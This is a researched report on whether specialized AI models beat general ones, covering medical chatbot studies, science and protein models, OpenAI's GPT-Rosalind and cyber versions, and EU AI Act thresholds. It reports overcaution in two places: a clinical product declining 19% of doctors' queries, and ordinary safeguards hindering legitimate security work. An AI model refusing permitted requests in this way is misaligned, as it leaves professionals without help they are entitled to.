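In *Rethinking RL as a Service and the Position of RL Infrastructure*, Yichuan Wang (2026) argues that most companies that could pay for specialized models should instead use the best general model, with good instructions, retrieval from their own documents, and software that guides the model through the work. A better general model comes out every few weeks, and a company can switch to it at once, whereas custom training is slow and usually starts from a weaker open model. Wang thinks selling custom training would become much more attractive if the training were perhaps 100 times faster.

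Wang allows for two exceptions. Some companies have data too sensitive to share with an AI developer, and others handle so many similar requests that a small model saves them money. Both could support a sizable market for adapted models, whether or not text runs short. If it does, Wang expects data from models' own interactions to become more important, which would make it more important to run reinforcement learning efficiently at large scale. The large AI companies can already do this.

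## Specialized language models against general ones

Yichuan Wang's advice to use the best general model is sound only if specialized models don't do the work much better. Researchers have compared the two in medicine, laboratory science and materials research. General models did better in many of the comparisons, but specialized models did better in several recent ones, and two medical studies from the same month reached opposite conclusions.

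### The first specialists

For years, many researchers assumed that a model trained on a field's own text would work best in that field. *Generalist large language models in a specialized world* describes how this belief led to many specialized models after 2018, and how large general models then began to cast doubt on it. In March 2023, the financial data company Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT, which it had trained from scratch on about equal amounts of financial and general text. GPT-4, which OpenAI released the same month, soon outscored BloombergGPT on several financial tests.

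Google's Med-PaLM had a similar history, although Google adapted it from a general model. *Promises and challenges of applying large language models in the healthcare domain* credits its successor, Med-PaLM 2, with superior medical knowledge and argues that training on medical text matters more than size. But with a prompting method called Medprompt, a general model without any medical training matched or beat medically trained ones on standard tests. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* describes the method, which shows the model worked examples chosen for each question, has it write out its reasoning, and repeats the question with the answer choices in a different order.

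### The Nature Medicine study

Hundreds of thousands of American doctors now use chatbots made for their profession, according to *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* (Palmer, 2026). Two of the best known are OpenEvidence, from a company valued at $12 billion, and UpToDate Expert AI, from the publisher Wolters Kluwer. Such products usually rely on retrieval from guidelines and journals. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* notes that the makers don't disclose the underlying models or how they trained them, so it's unclear whether the products also use models adapted for medicine.

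On June 12, 2026, the journal Nature Medicine published a comparison of these two products with three general models. Researchers from NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, and the University of Texas at Austin used three sets of questions:

- 500 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, in the style of the American medical licensing exam.
- 500 items from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations, which a panel of three AI models graded.
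- 100 queries that NYU doctors had put to the hospital's internal version of GPT. Twelve physicians rated the answers from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written them.

Dennstädt, in *Medicine*, gives the scores.

| System | MedQA (%) | HealthBench (of 100) | Doctors' queries (of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 | 3.62 |
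| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 | 3.17 |
| Google AI Overview | not tested | not tested | 3.27 |

The general models scored higher on all three sets, but MedQA hardly separates the two groups. OpenEvidence answered only three fewer MedQA questions correctly than Claude, while Claude answered 36 fewer than Gemini. The gap on the doctors' queries is more informative. The clinical products scored about the same there as the AI answers that Google shows above its search results.

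UpToDate declined to answer 19% of the doctors' queries, compared with 1 to 3% for the general models. The physicians' safety ratings did not differ significantly between systems, but in written comments they often criticized OpenEvidence for missing clinical content and for omissions that could affect safety.

The NYU team suspects that broader training data and faster development helped the general models more than medical specialization helped the clinical products. The team had already found, in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), that earlier general models (GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) outperformed the same two products on 1,000 items from MedQA and HealthBench.

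### The companies' objections

OpenEvidence's main objection was contamination. MedQA and HealthBench are public, so a general model may have seen the answers in training. Daniel Nadler, the company's chief executive, said OpenEvidence had chosen not to train on either benchmark. According to Spichak's *Generalist Versus Specialist*, the journal's reviewers had raised the same problem, and the NYU team added the doctors' queries in response. Those queries were never public, so contamination can't explain the gap on them.

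Wolters Kluwer's chief medical officer, Peter Bonis, objected that AI graders give higher scores to answers that resemble their own. GPT-5.2 did win on HealthBench, which OpenAI built. But Gemini and Claude also beat both clinical products by more than 14 points, so a preference for OpenAI's style would not explain the whole result. AI graders could still favor general models as a group.

The doctors' queries have weaknesses too. The NYU team published its scoring guide and some sample questions but not the full set, and OpenEvidence complained that nobody could see how the team had chosen them. The queries came from doctors who were using a GPT model, and doctors may ask different questions of a product that cites medical literature. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher not involved in the study, said that overall ratings favor models that write fluently. She and another outside expert, Adam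 Rodman, still found the doctors' queries the most compelling part of the study.

OpenEvidence also accused the researchers of an undisclosed conflict of interest. It said they had asked for access to its system to power a competing medical AI at NYU, and that after it refused, "this paper coincidentally appeared". The company asked Nature Medicine for a retraction and a public apology. Eric Oermann, the senior author, replied that the team stood by its results and had disclosed its relevant interests as the hospital and the journal required. If true, the accusation would not change the scores, but it would be a reason to look harder at how the team selected its questions.

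Nadler told Palmer that his company, OpenEvidence, would give researchers access only case by case and not for multiple-choice tests. About six weeks later, the company announced that its new Darwin model was the first to score 100% on MedQA, a multiple-choice test (Bruce, 2026, *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*). This is a seller's claim based on the kind of test it had rejected, and it is weak evidence of how Darwin compares with general models on real questions.

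### The opposite result

Three days after the NYU study appeared, OpenEvidence proposed a new comparison to another group of researchers. Less than two weeks later, the group published *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026). It used 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence. Practicing physicians saw two anonymous answers to each question in their own specialty and chose the better one on five criteria. The general models were Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, all with web search.

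Feng and colleagues scored each system by its win difference, the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored 24.7, Claude −1.5, Gemini −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1. OpenEvidence also led on the other four criteria, most clearly on the quality of its sources, where it scored 38.8. But ties were common. When physicians compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5 on accuracy, they preferred OpenEvidence in 45% of comparisons, preferred GPT-5.5 in 15%, and rated the two about equal in the rest.

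GPT-5.5 may have done poorly partly because its answers were short. It gave the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons, and every system did better when its answer was the longer one. Claude, Gemini and OpenEvidence wrote answers of similar length, so length can't explain OpenEvidence's lead over the other two.

OpenEvidence supplied the study's questions, ran the survey and paid the physicians who took part. It emailed 12,000 physicians, and 149 (1.2%) completed the evaluation. About half of the graders had OpenEvidence accounts, and the product's lead was smaller among those without one. In the study's favor, the researchers had no affiliation with the company, fixed their analysis in advance and published the questions, answers and ratings.

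Feng and colleagues suggest that the two studies disagree partly because their questions came from different products. Oermann told Palmer that NYU doctors tended to ask short questions, while those in the new study were much longer. But the source of the questions can't be the whole explanation, because the studies also disagree on HealthBench. Physicians in the Feng study preferred OpenEvidence on 187 HealthBench questions, with a win difference of 14.1 on accuracy, while in the NYU study OpenEvidence trailed every general model on HealthBench.

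Progress in the general models can't explain the reversal either, since it would have widened their lead, and both studies tested Gemini 3.1 Pro. The most likely explanations are differences in grading and changes to OpenEvidence. In the NYU study, AI models graded the HealthBench answers, whereas in the later study specialists compared answers directly. OpenEvidence may also have improved between the two tests, but it had no version number, so outsiders can't check. In *A new paper compares Gemini with Open evidence with ChatGPT*, Prasad points out that the NYU team ran its tests in fall 2025 and February 2026, and calls the paper already obsolete.

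### Two further medical tests

Clinical products also did well on NOHARM, a benchmark of harmful errors that ARISE, a research network that includes Stanford physicians, built from real requests doctors had sent to specialists. Palmer reports that OpenEvidence and three other clinical products made severe errors in 2.9 to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9 to 24.6% for general models. Most of these errors were failures to make a critical recommendation. This is the strongest medical result for specialized products, because ARISE is independent of the companies. However, before ARISE released these scores, it had shown companies their earlier results and published sample cases and its grading rules, so they may have had a chance to adjust their products.

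Chinese researchers tested ten systems in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Every system correctly answered at least 311 of 319 multiple-choice questions about medical guidelines, but their scores differed more when they had to apply the guidelines to patients. Overall, two medical systems, Baichuan-M4 and OpenEvidence, scored 0.563 and 0.449 out of 1, while the best general model, Kimi-K3, scored 0.446.

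OpenEvidence's lead over Kimi-K3 is negligible, and its rank varied by task. It came first of ten on cases built from real laboratory reports and seventh on cases that stated the clinical question. Baichuan-M4 came second on the laboratory cases and first on the others. On the laboratory cases, it was best at citing the right evidence but worst at recommending what to do next, where GPT-5.6 Sol was best.

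The scoring probably favored products designed to cite sources. About a quarter of the criteria for the laboratory cases required an answer to state the relevant medical rule and name a source for it. This helps doctors check an answer, but a general model can lose points for leaving out a citation even if its advice is right. Zhao and colleagues also warn against drawing conclusions about medical systems in general, since they tested only two and had to use OpenEvidence through its website.

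### Smaller medical models

Google's MedGemma is a better test of adaptation than the clinical products because its weights are open and its starting point, the general model Gemma 3, is known. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports that MedGemma beat much larger general models on some medical images. Larger models often did better overall, but the most expensive one cost 500 times as much to run as the 4-billion-parameter MedGemma. On general tests, MedGemma did only slightly worse than Gemma models of the same size.

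These results come from MedGemma's developers. A separate study, *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, also found mixed results for medical models. The 27-billion-parameter MedGemma often ranked second, but the other medical models did no better than several general ones. The models differed in age, size and training, so the comparison doesn't show that medical training is useless.

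A very small model can outperform larger ones if the task is narrow enough. *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* describes sorting patients' online requests into categories, such as prescription refills. A model with only 0.1 billion parameters, trained on the hospital's own data, did better than both the general Qwen2.5-7B and HuatuoGPT-II, a medical model. The comparison was unequal, as the researchers acknowledge, because neither of the larger models had trained on that data. But HuatuoGPT-II's lower performance suggests that training on the hospital's categories mattered more than medical training.

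### Reading laboratory results

General models did much better than science models in *Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The test, known as SEE, has 1,116 questions in chemistry, biology and materials science that require models to draw conclusions from experimental evidence such as spectra and microscope images. The 24 general models averaged 37.3% and the four science models 25.0%. The best general model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 54.9%.

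The averages are weaker evidence against specialization than they appear. All four science models belong to one family, Intern-S, because few other science models can process images. The general group includes the world's most capable models, and Han and colleagues note that they did not separate the effect of specialization from those of size and training. One version of Intern-S2 scored 29.0%, ahead of several mid-ranking general models.

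SEE scores also depend heavily on vision. Removing the images lowered scores by 14.5 points on average, and the most common cause of error was imprecise reading of an image. A science model could be good at chemistry and still fail because it misread a graph. Alibaba, which ran the test, also makes the Qwen models it tested, but none of them came first.

### The strongest counterexample

A small adapted model matched the best general model in *FrontierMat* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark contains 330 multiple-choice problems from recent materials research, some of it unpublished. A typical problem describes an experiment and asks what the researchers found. Adapting Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open-weight model with 35 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active, raised its score from 36.7% to 55.4%. GPT-6 Astra, the best general model, scored 53.7%, with a 95% interval of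 48.9 to 58.4 that includes the adapted model's score.

Chen and colleagues first trained Qwen further on 10.9 billion tokens. Most of these came from 2.1 million materials science papers, and a fifth were general text, which helps a model keep its other skills. They gave more weight to papers that seemed useful for problems linking a material's fine structure to its large-scale behavior. Next, they fine-tuned the model on 133,000 examples. Finally, they gave a copy of the model the evidence behind each problem and trained the original to give similar answers without it.

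The further pretraining took about 2 × 10^20 FLOP (by the rule C ≈ 6ND), less than a millionth of the compute for a large 2026 model. This estimate excludes the other steps and Qwen's original training. The average score on six general benchmarks rose from 79.0% to 79.8%, although the score on one fell by 2.3 points.

Chen and colleagues built both the benchmark and the winning model. They say no FrontierMat problem entered the training, but they used the benchmark's results to decide what to improve in training. Their papers mainly cover composites and two-dimensional materials, and the benchmark overrepresents composites. GPT-6 Astra had no such preparation and no access to tools.

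Part of the gain may also come from skill at this question format. Most of the problems have several correct options. An answer with any wrong option scores zero, while an incomplete answer with no wrong options earns half a point. Four of the five general models analyzed selected all the correct options plus at least one wrong one on 35 to 49% of these problems. GPT-6 Astra did so on 19% and the adapted model on 5%. The adapted model's lower rate may come from more knowledge of materials or from having learned when to leave an option out.

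The adapted model also gained on three benchmarks from other teams, by 14.0 points on MatSciBench, 8.6 on MSQA and 0.1 on MaScQA, where Qwen already scored 94.8%. The adaptation therefore improved the model's materials science, but by less than the FrontierMat score suggests. None of the three comparisons included GPT-6 Astra, so only the makers' own benchmark shows the adapted model level with it.

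### What explains the conflicting results

The table shows the main results. When a test included several specialized or general models, the table gives the best result of each type, except for SEE, where it gives averages.

| Field and test | Specialist | Kind | General rival | Specialist's score | General score | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, queries from NYU doctors (of 4) | OpenEvidence | Product with retrieval | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.24 | 3.62 | NYU and University of Texas |
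| Medicine, queries from OpenEvidence users (win difference on accuracy) | OpenEvidence | Product with retrieval | Claude Opus 4.8 | 24.7 | −1.5 | Feng and colleagues, with OpenEvidence |
| Medicine, NOHARM (severe errors, lower is better) | Best of four clinical products | Usually retrieval | Best general model | 2.9% | 8.9% | ARISE |
| Medicine, applying evidence in Chinese (of 1) | Baichuan-M4 | Medical model | Kimi-K3 | 0.563 | 0.446 | Zhao and colleagues |
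| Laboratory science, SEE | Four Intern-S models | Science models | 24 models | 25.0% | 37.3% | Han and colleagues, at Alibaba |
| Materials, FrontierMat | Adapted Qwen3.5 | Adapted model | GPT-6 Astra | 55.4% | 53.7% | Chen and colleagues, the specialist's makers |

These comparisons mix the question of whether specialization improves a given model with whether a specialized model beats the best general one available. Specialization usually does improve a model in the chosen field. The adapted Qwen gained 18.7 points over the standard version, and Doll and colleagues' German medical models also improved on the general models they came from. Beating the best general models is much harder, because they are usually larger. Ghassemi told Spichak that once general models are large enough to take in a specialty's data, they often outperform smaller specialized ones.

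The clinical products raise a different difficulty, because their underlying models are secret. If OpenEvidence runs on another company's general model, its wins show the value of a good medical library and well-designed answers, and a hospital could add both to a general model it chose itself. Feng and colleagues interpret their result in much the same way, saying that it shows what customization can achieve for a particular group of users and that general models may still be able to serve the same purpose. But retrieval doesn't guarantee a win, since it can bring up the wrong references, and the general models in their study could search the web too.

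None of the specialized models that won these comparisons is known to be a language model trained from scratch on one field. Med-PaLM, MedGemma and the adapted Qwen all started from general models, so a shortage of text that held back general models would also hold back later specialized models built the same way. (Models of proteins, genomes and weather are a separate case because they are trained mostly on other kinds of data.) The adapted Qwen also kept its general abilities, so it isn't a narrow model.

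Overall, general models tend to do better when a question requires a mix of knowledge, reasoning and clear explanation, while specialized models can do better when developers have tailored them closely to one kind of task. Some doctors already divide their work this way. Rodman, who directs AI programs at a medical education center, told Spichak that he looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but takes a tricky case to a general model for a second opinion.

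## Science models and the developers' own domain versions

The clearest successes of specialized AI are models that work with data other than ordinary language. They predict the weather, the shapes of proteins and the effects of mutations, and written benchmarks don't measure these abilities. Frontier developers have also begun to sell versions of their general models specialized for biology and cybersecurity. Both kinds are already in use, so they show what has led developers to specialize so far.

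### Models of proteins, genomes and weather

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shape from the chain. In the 2020 round of CASP, a competition to predict structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published, AlphaFold 2 reached a median accuracy of 92.4 out of 100, close to the accuracy of laboratory measurement. It was trained on only about 170,000 known structures, along with large databases of protein sequences.

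Genome models make predictions from DNA. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and partners released in 2025, learned to predict the next letter of DNA from 9.3 trillion letters, much as a language model learns from text. It sorts mutations in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, into harmless and potentially harmful ones with more than 90% accuracy. DeepMind's AlphaGenome predicts how cells use a stretch of DNA up to a million letters long, such as which genes are active in which tissues. At its launch in 2025, it matched or beat the best existing models on 24 of 26 tests of how well models predict the effects of mutations.

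DeepMind's weather model GenCast (2024) was more accurate than the leading European ensemble forecast on 97.2% of 1,320 targets. Each target was a quantity, such as wind speed, at a given height and a given number of days ahead.

Specialized models lead in these fields partly because the data is not web text but DNA sequences, measured structures and decades of weather records. A model can learn a lot from such data without human explanations. *AI for Biologists* (2026) reports that protein language models, which train on amino acid sequences alone, group amino acids by electric charge and by how strongly they repel water. The output also differs from text, since a weather model, for example, has to produce numbers for the whole globe.

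Developers can also use physical measurements to tell whether a change to a protein model has helped, without asking experts to judge its output. ProteinGym, a benchmark that *ProtLingo* (2026) describes, compares predictions with laboratory measurements of about 2.4 million protein variants.

A shortage of text didn't cause any of this. DeepMind built AlphaFold 2 several years before public text is forecast to run out, and more web pages would not have removed the need for it. These models also take little compute to train by frontier standards. Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters, so the rule C ≈ 6ND gives about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a six-hundredth of Nesov's estimate for the largest models of 2026. Rules that apply only above a compute threshold may therefore not cover such models.

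### Mathematics went the other way

In 2024, mathematics also seemed to need specialized models. DeepMind's AlphaProof combined a pretrained language model with reinforcement learning and wrote its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Together with a geometry system, it solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring one point short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into Lean, and some solutions took up to three days.

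A year later, general language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six new problems, enough for gold. They wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limit. General models have since gone far beyond olympiad problems.

Proofs are text, so a general model can write them directly, and its training can easily include mathematics with verifiers. A folded protein is a set of coordinates, and checking a new design requires a laboratory. AlphaFold is therefore harder for general models to replace than AlphaProof, though replacing it may still be possible.

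### General models in biology

OpenAI published a protein-design preprint in November 2026 with the subtitle *Beyond Specialized Models*. According to OpenAI's summary of it, *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, the models design structures and sequences using reasoning and code. In the first experiment, GPT-6.2 designed small proteins to bind to five human proteins. A partner company, Onava, tested 322 designs, and 35 bound.

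Specialized models did part of the protein design work. In *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*, Faisal (2026) explains that GPT-6.2 proposed the shapes, a model called SolubleMPNN chose the amino acids, and two structure predictors, Boltz-2 and ESMFold2, filtered the candidates before testing. The table combines Faisal's figures with those in 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report.

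| Task | General model | Specialized model |
|---|---|---|
| New proteins that bound their target in the laboratory | GPT-6.2, with specialist help: 10.9% | RFdiffusion: 19% |
| Designing a protein around a given part (MotifBench) | OpenAI's internal model: 43.7% | RFdiffusion: 27.8% |
| Fitting a small molecule to a protein (PoseBusters) | GPT-6.2: 93% | DiffDock-L: 50% |
| Predicting a structure from its sequence (TM-score, at most 1) | OpenAI's best internal model: 0.38 | ESMFold2: 0.93 |

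The first row compares separate experiments on partly different targets. RFdiffusion and DiffDock-L date from 2023 and 2024, so a general model that beats them isn't necessarily ahead of the best specialists of 2026. OpenAI also acknowledges that some benchmark scores may reflect memorization, because the structures were public. The general model is far behind on AlphaFold's task, shown in the last row. Researchers usually take a TM-score above 0.5 to mean that a prediction has the right overall fold.

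General models did better when they started from a known structure and only had to write a new sequence for it. In that experiment, 85% of the designs for one target bound to it, as did 62% of the designs for another.

In *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence* (2026), Mungall and Joachimiak of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory tested what general models can tell from a protein's sequence alone. They changed one amino acid in each copy of a set of enzymes, either one the enzyme is thought to need for its chemical reaction or a similar one elsewhere in the sequence. Claude Fable 5.2 classified only 3 of the 58 proteins with the critical change as active, but all 58 with the other change. The model evidently used the details of the sequence instead of just recognizing the enzyme's family. Some predictions may still be wrong,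 since nobody measured the altered enzymes' activity.

The same tests suggest fast progress. Fable 5.2 named a correct protein family for 39 of 45 proteins, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 did so for 7. Mungall and Joachimiak didn't run any specialized tools, but they cite a benchmark in which 13 general models ranked protein variants. The best general model beat most specialized models that use only the sequence, but not the leading one.

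Specialized models are also improving. *A General Harness for Protein Foundation Model Fitness Prediction* (2026) reports that VenusREM2, a specialized model, set a new record on ProteinGym. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.556 with measured effects, which is 0.038 above the previous best but well below a perfect 1.

Ouyang argues in *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning* that people have been too quick to declare specialized models obsolete. He points out that recent general models seem to have trained on large amounts of biological data, so they may be remembering proteins. Recall can't easily explain the results of Mungall and Joachimiak's test of Fable 5.2 on 12 proteins whose structures had only just been released and had no close match in the public database. The model identified the local structure (helix, strand or neither) for 76% of positions, compared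 with 57% for the best constant guess. But Mungall and Joachimiak didn't establish when the models' training data ended, and identifying local structure is much easier than predicting the whole fold.

Ouyang is probably right that training data matters a great deal. Mungall and Joachimiak describe earlier work which found that two recent Claude models could predict the next amino acid in little-studied proteins about as well as dedicated protein models, while models from other companies showed little or no such ability. If general reasoning skill were the cause, the best models from every company should have this ability. More likely, Anthropic's training data contained more protein sequences. If so, general models are catching up by training on the specialists' data, much as they train on environments for office work.

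Adding this data to a general model may weaken its general abilities. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026, *Calpha*) taught a Qwen language model to produce protein structures by passing its internal representation of each amino acid to a separate structure module. The model's score on 350 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, fell from 77.4% to 70.3%, a drop of about 25 questions. This is a clear case of negative transfer, though a different mix of training data might reduce it.

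A developer can avoid this cost by letting the general model call specialists as tools. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview run protein-design campaigns of 24 to 48 hours against 16 targets. Working from one set of instructions, the general models researched each target, installed and ran open-source specialist models for design and structure prediction, and delivered 30 ranked designs per target. No person made any design decisions. Because general models can use specialists this way, better general models could increase the demand for specialists.

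### GPT-Rosalind

OpenAI had already built GPT-4b micro, a model for protein engineering, from a scaled-down version of GPT-4o. GPT-Rosalind followed on April 16, 2026. It is broader and is the company's first series of models for the life sciences. Scientists can use it to review literature, analyze genetic data and plan experiments.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) reports that the first version of GPT‑Rosalind beat GPT-5.4, the general model of the time, on 6 of 11 tasks in LABBench2, a benchmark of research work. It improved most at designing the DNA and enzymes for cloning experiments. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, tested it on unpublished RNA sequences. The best of ten attempts ranked above the 95th percentile of human experts at predicting what the sequences do, and around the 84th at designing new ones. Counting only the best attempt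 makes the model look more reliable than it is.

OpenAI didn't name the underlying general model in the launch announcement, but later versions are named after their underlying models. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* describes an update that combines GPT-5.5's coding and tool use with more knowledge of chemistry and genomics. The updated model scored slightly to moderately higher than GPT-5.5 on three of OpenAI's own benchmarks.

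| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Updated GPT-Rosalind | Reduction in tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedChemBench (drug chemistry) | 25.1% | 27.5% | 7.2% |
| GeneBench (genetic data analysis) | 20.4% | 21.6% | 31% |
| LabWorkBench (laboratory protocols) | 55.8% | 63.2% | 5.3% |

OpenAI's product page, *Rosalind*, presents the GeneBench result as a 53.7% increase in performance per token. Most of that comes from shorter output, since accuracy rose by only 1.2 points. Even the largest gain in the table is well below the 18.7 points that Chen and colleagues' materials training added to Qwen3.5. The tests differ, but a likely reason for the smaller gains is that a frontier general model's training already covers much of what domain training would add.

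OpenAI has always restricted access to GPT-Rosalind. At first, only vetted enterprise customers in the United States could use it. They had to be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and limit access to approved users. In May, OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announced access for vetted biodefense developers and US government partners. On September 11, OpenAI ended the research preview and made the model available worldwide, but still only to organizations that pass its review. In October, *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* announced sponsored access for eligible laboratories.

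*GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes the two tiers of access that OpenAI now offers. The Discovery tier covers everyday work and uses the GPT-5.5 generation of Rosalind with stricter monitoring. The Research tier is for "frontier biological work" and includes GPT-6 Rosalind Research, for which OpenAI published safety documentation on October 30. An organization approved for Discovery needs a further review before it can use the Research models.

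### Versions for cybersecurity

The pattern was similar in cybersecurity. In February 2026, OpenAI began a program of identity checks, described in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). At the time, OpenAI considered GPT-5.3-Codex its most capable model for cybersecurity. In April it added another model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, for the program's most thoroughly vetted users.

GPT-5.4-Cyber is a fine-tuned version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer requests. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) explains that security workers often need help with tasks that attackers also perform, and that ordinary safeguards can hinder them. The model can also help them analyze a compiled program for weaknesses without its source code. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) introduced its successor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, in a limited preview on May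 7, two weeks after the release of GPT-5.5.

Such a domain version can be more dangerous in its field than the general model, because the developer has deliberately loosened its safeguards. The developer vets users to try to make up for this. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes the change as a shift from restricting what models can do to checking who uses them.

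### Why OpenAI built them

OpenAI's explanations for these models don't mention a shortage of training text. According to Ars Technica's *OpenAI starts offering a biology-tuned LLM* (2026), Yunyun Wang, who leads OpenAI's life sciences products, said that researchers face more genetic and protein data than any one person can take in, spread across many specialized subfields. GPT-Rosalind is supposed to help them use this existing data.

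Commercial demand is an obvious motive. OpenAI named Amgen, Moderna and Thermo Fisher Scientific as customers at launch and later added Novo Nordisk. Drug companies can pay for a product that fits their work, even if it scores only a few points higher than the general model.

Developers' wish to control access best explains the cybersecurity models, because they differ from the general models mainly in refusing less. It also explains much of how OpenAI sells GPT-Rosalind. Anyone can use OpenAI's life sciences plugin, which connects its ordinary models to more than 50 databases and tools, but only approved users get the specialized model. A separate model lets OpenAI give scientists more freedom without giving it to everyone, but it also leaves OpenAI to decide who gets the capability.

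Company statements are imperfect evidence, because a developer running out of text would have little reason to advertise it. But the products don't suggest that scarcity drove specialization either. OpenAI has rebuilt GPT-Rosalind on newer general models rather than replacing them with it, so GPT-Rosalind depends on their progress, as other adapted models do. OpenAI also says it doesn't train on enterprise customers' data by default, which would be a strange choice if GPT-Rosalind's main purpose were to collect scarce data from drug companies.

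OpenAI doesn't seem to expect the advantage of domain training to last. When it announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, it predicted that the capabilities of future models "will rapidly exceed even the best purpose-built models of today." It could still have a reason to offer separate versions after that, because deciding which users can work with fewer safeguards would matter more with a more capable general model.

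## Which models the rules would cover

OpenAI decides for itself who may use GPT-Rosalind. Public rules for frontier models mostly apply according to how general a model is, how much compute its training took and how much money its developer makes. A specialized model can therefore fall outside these rules even if it is dangerous in its own field.

Suppose a developer trains 100 specialists from scratch, each with 50 billion parameters and 1 trillion training tokens. By the rule C ≈ 6ND, each one takes 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Together they take 3 × 10^25 FLOP, as much as one general model with 500 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens.

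### The European Union

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models, the companies that develop these models and put them on the market under their own name. The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently do many different tasks, which is hard to check. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a simpler test. A model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The compute threshold is about what it takes to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data.

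Each of the 100 specialists is at three times this figure. If they are language models, the Commission would at first treat them as general-purpose, but the developer could argue that they are too narrow. One of the Commission's examples of a model outside the rules took 10^24 FLOP to train but can only transcribe speech.

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* explains that a model modified to be particularly good in one domain can still be general-purpose, so a narrow subject alone doesn't exempt it. A medical model that can also summarize, translate and write letters would probably count. Models that don't produce language are more likely to be exempt. Training Evo 2 took more than 20 times the Commission's compute threshold, but the model doesn't meet the output requirement because it generates DNA.

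According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers' basic duties are to document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models may be exempt from the documentation duty.

The Act places stricter duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. These providers must test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The single general model in the example uses three times that amount, while each specialist uses only 3% of it.

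A provider whose model is above the threshold can seek an exemption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The provider bears the burden of proof, its duties continue in the meantime, and safeguards don't count as grounds for an exemption. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them and has been able to impose fines since August 2, 2026.

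Even a large general model can fall near the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Pretraining DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, so about 3% more compute in later training would put it over. The Commission chose compute because it combines model size and training data in one number that providers can estimate in advance. A data shortage would make that number a worse guide to capability, because training repeatedly on the same text adds much more to compute than to effective data.

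The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk, based on criteria such as its capabilities, number of users and access to tools. It could use this power on an orchestrator, a general model that hands work to specialized models, but not on a dangerous model that is truly narrow, because the power covers only general-purpose models.

Coverage also depends on how the developer builds the specialists. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the main pretraining run as part of that model's lifecycle. If OpenAI made a version of GPT-Rosalind from the same pretraining run as a general GPT model, the two would count as one model. A hundred specialists that branched off from one run would also count as one, and on a literal reading their compute would add up. The total might still be too small to matter, because training one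 50-billion-parameter model and adapting it a hundred times takes only about 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

### When another company adapts the model

The law firm Orrick notes in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) that the AI Act doesn't settle who is responsible after another company fine-tunes a model. The Commission treats the modifier as a provider if the change uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) adds that this threshold never applies to the original provider.

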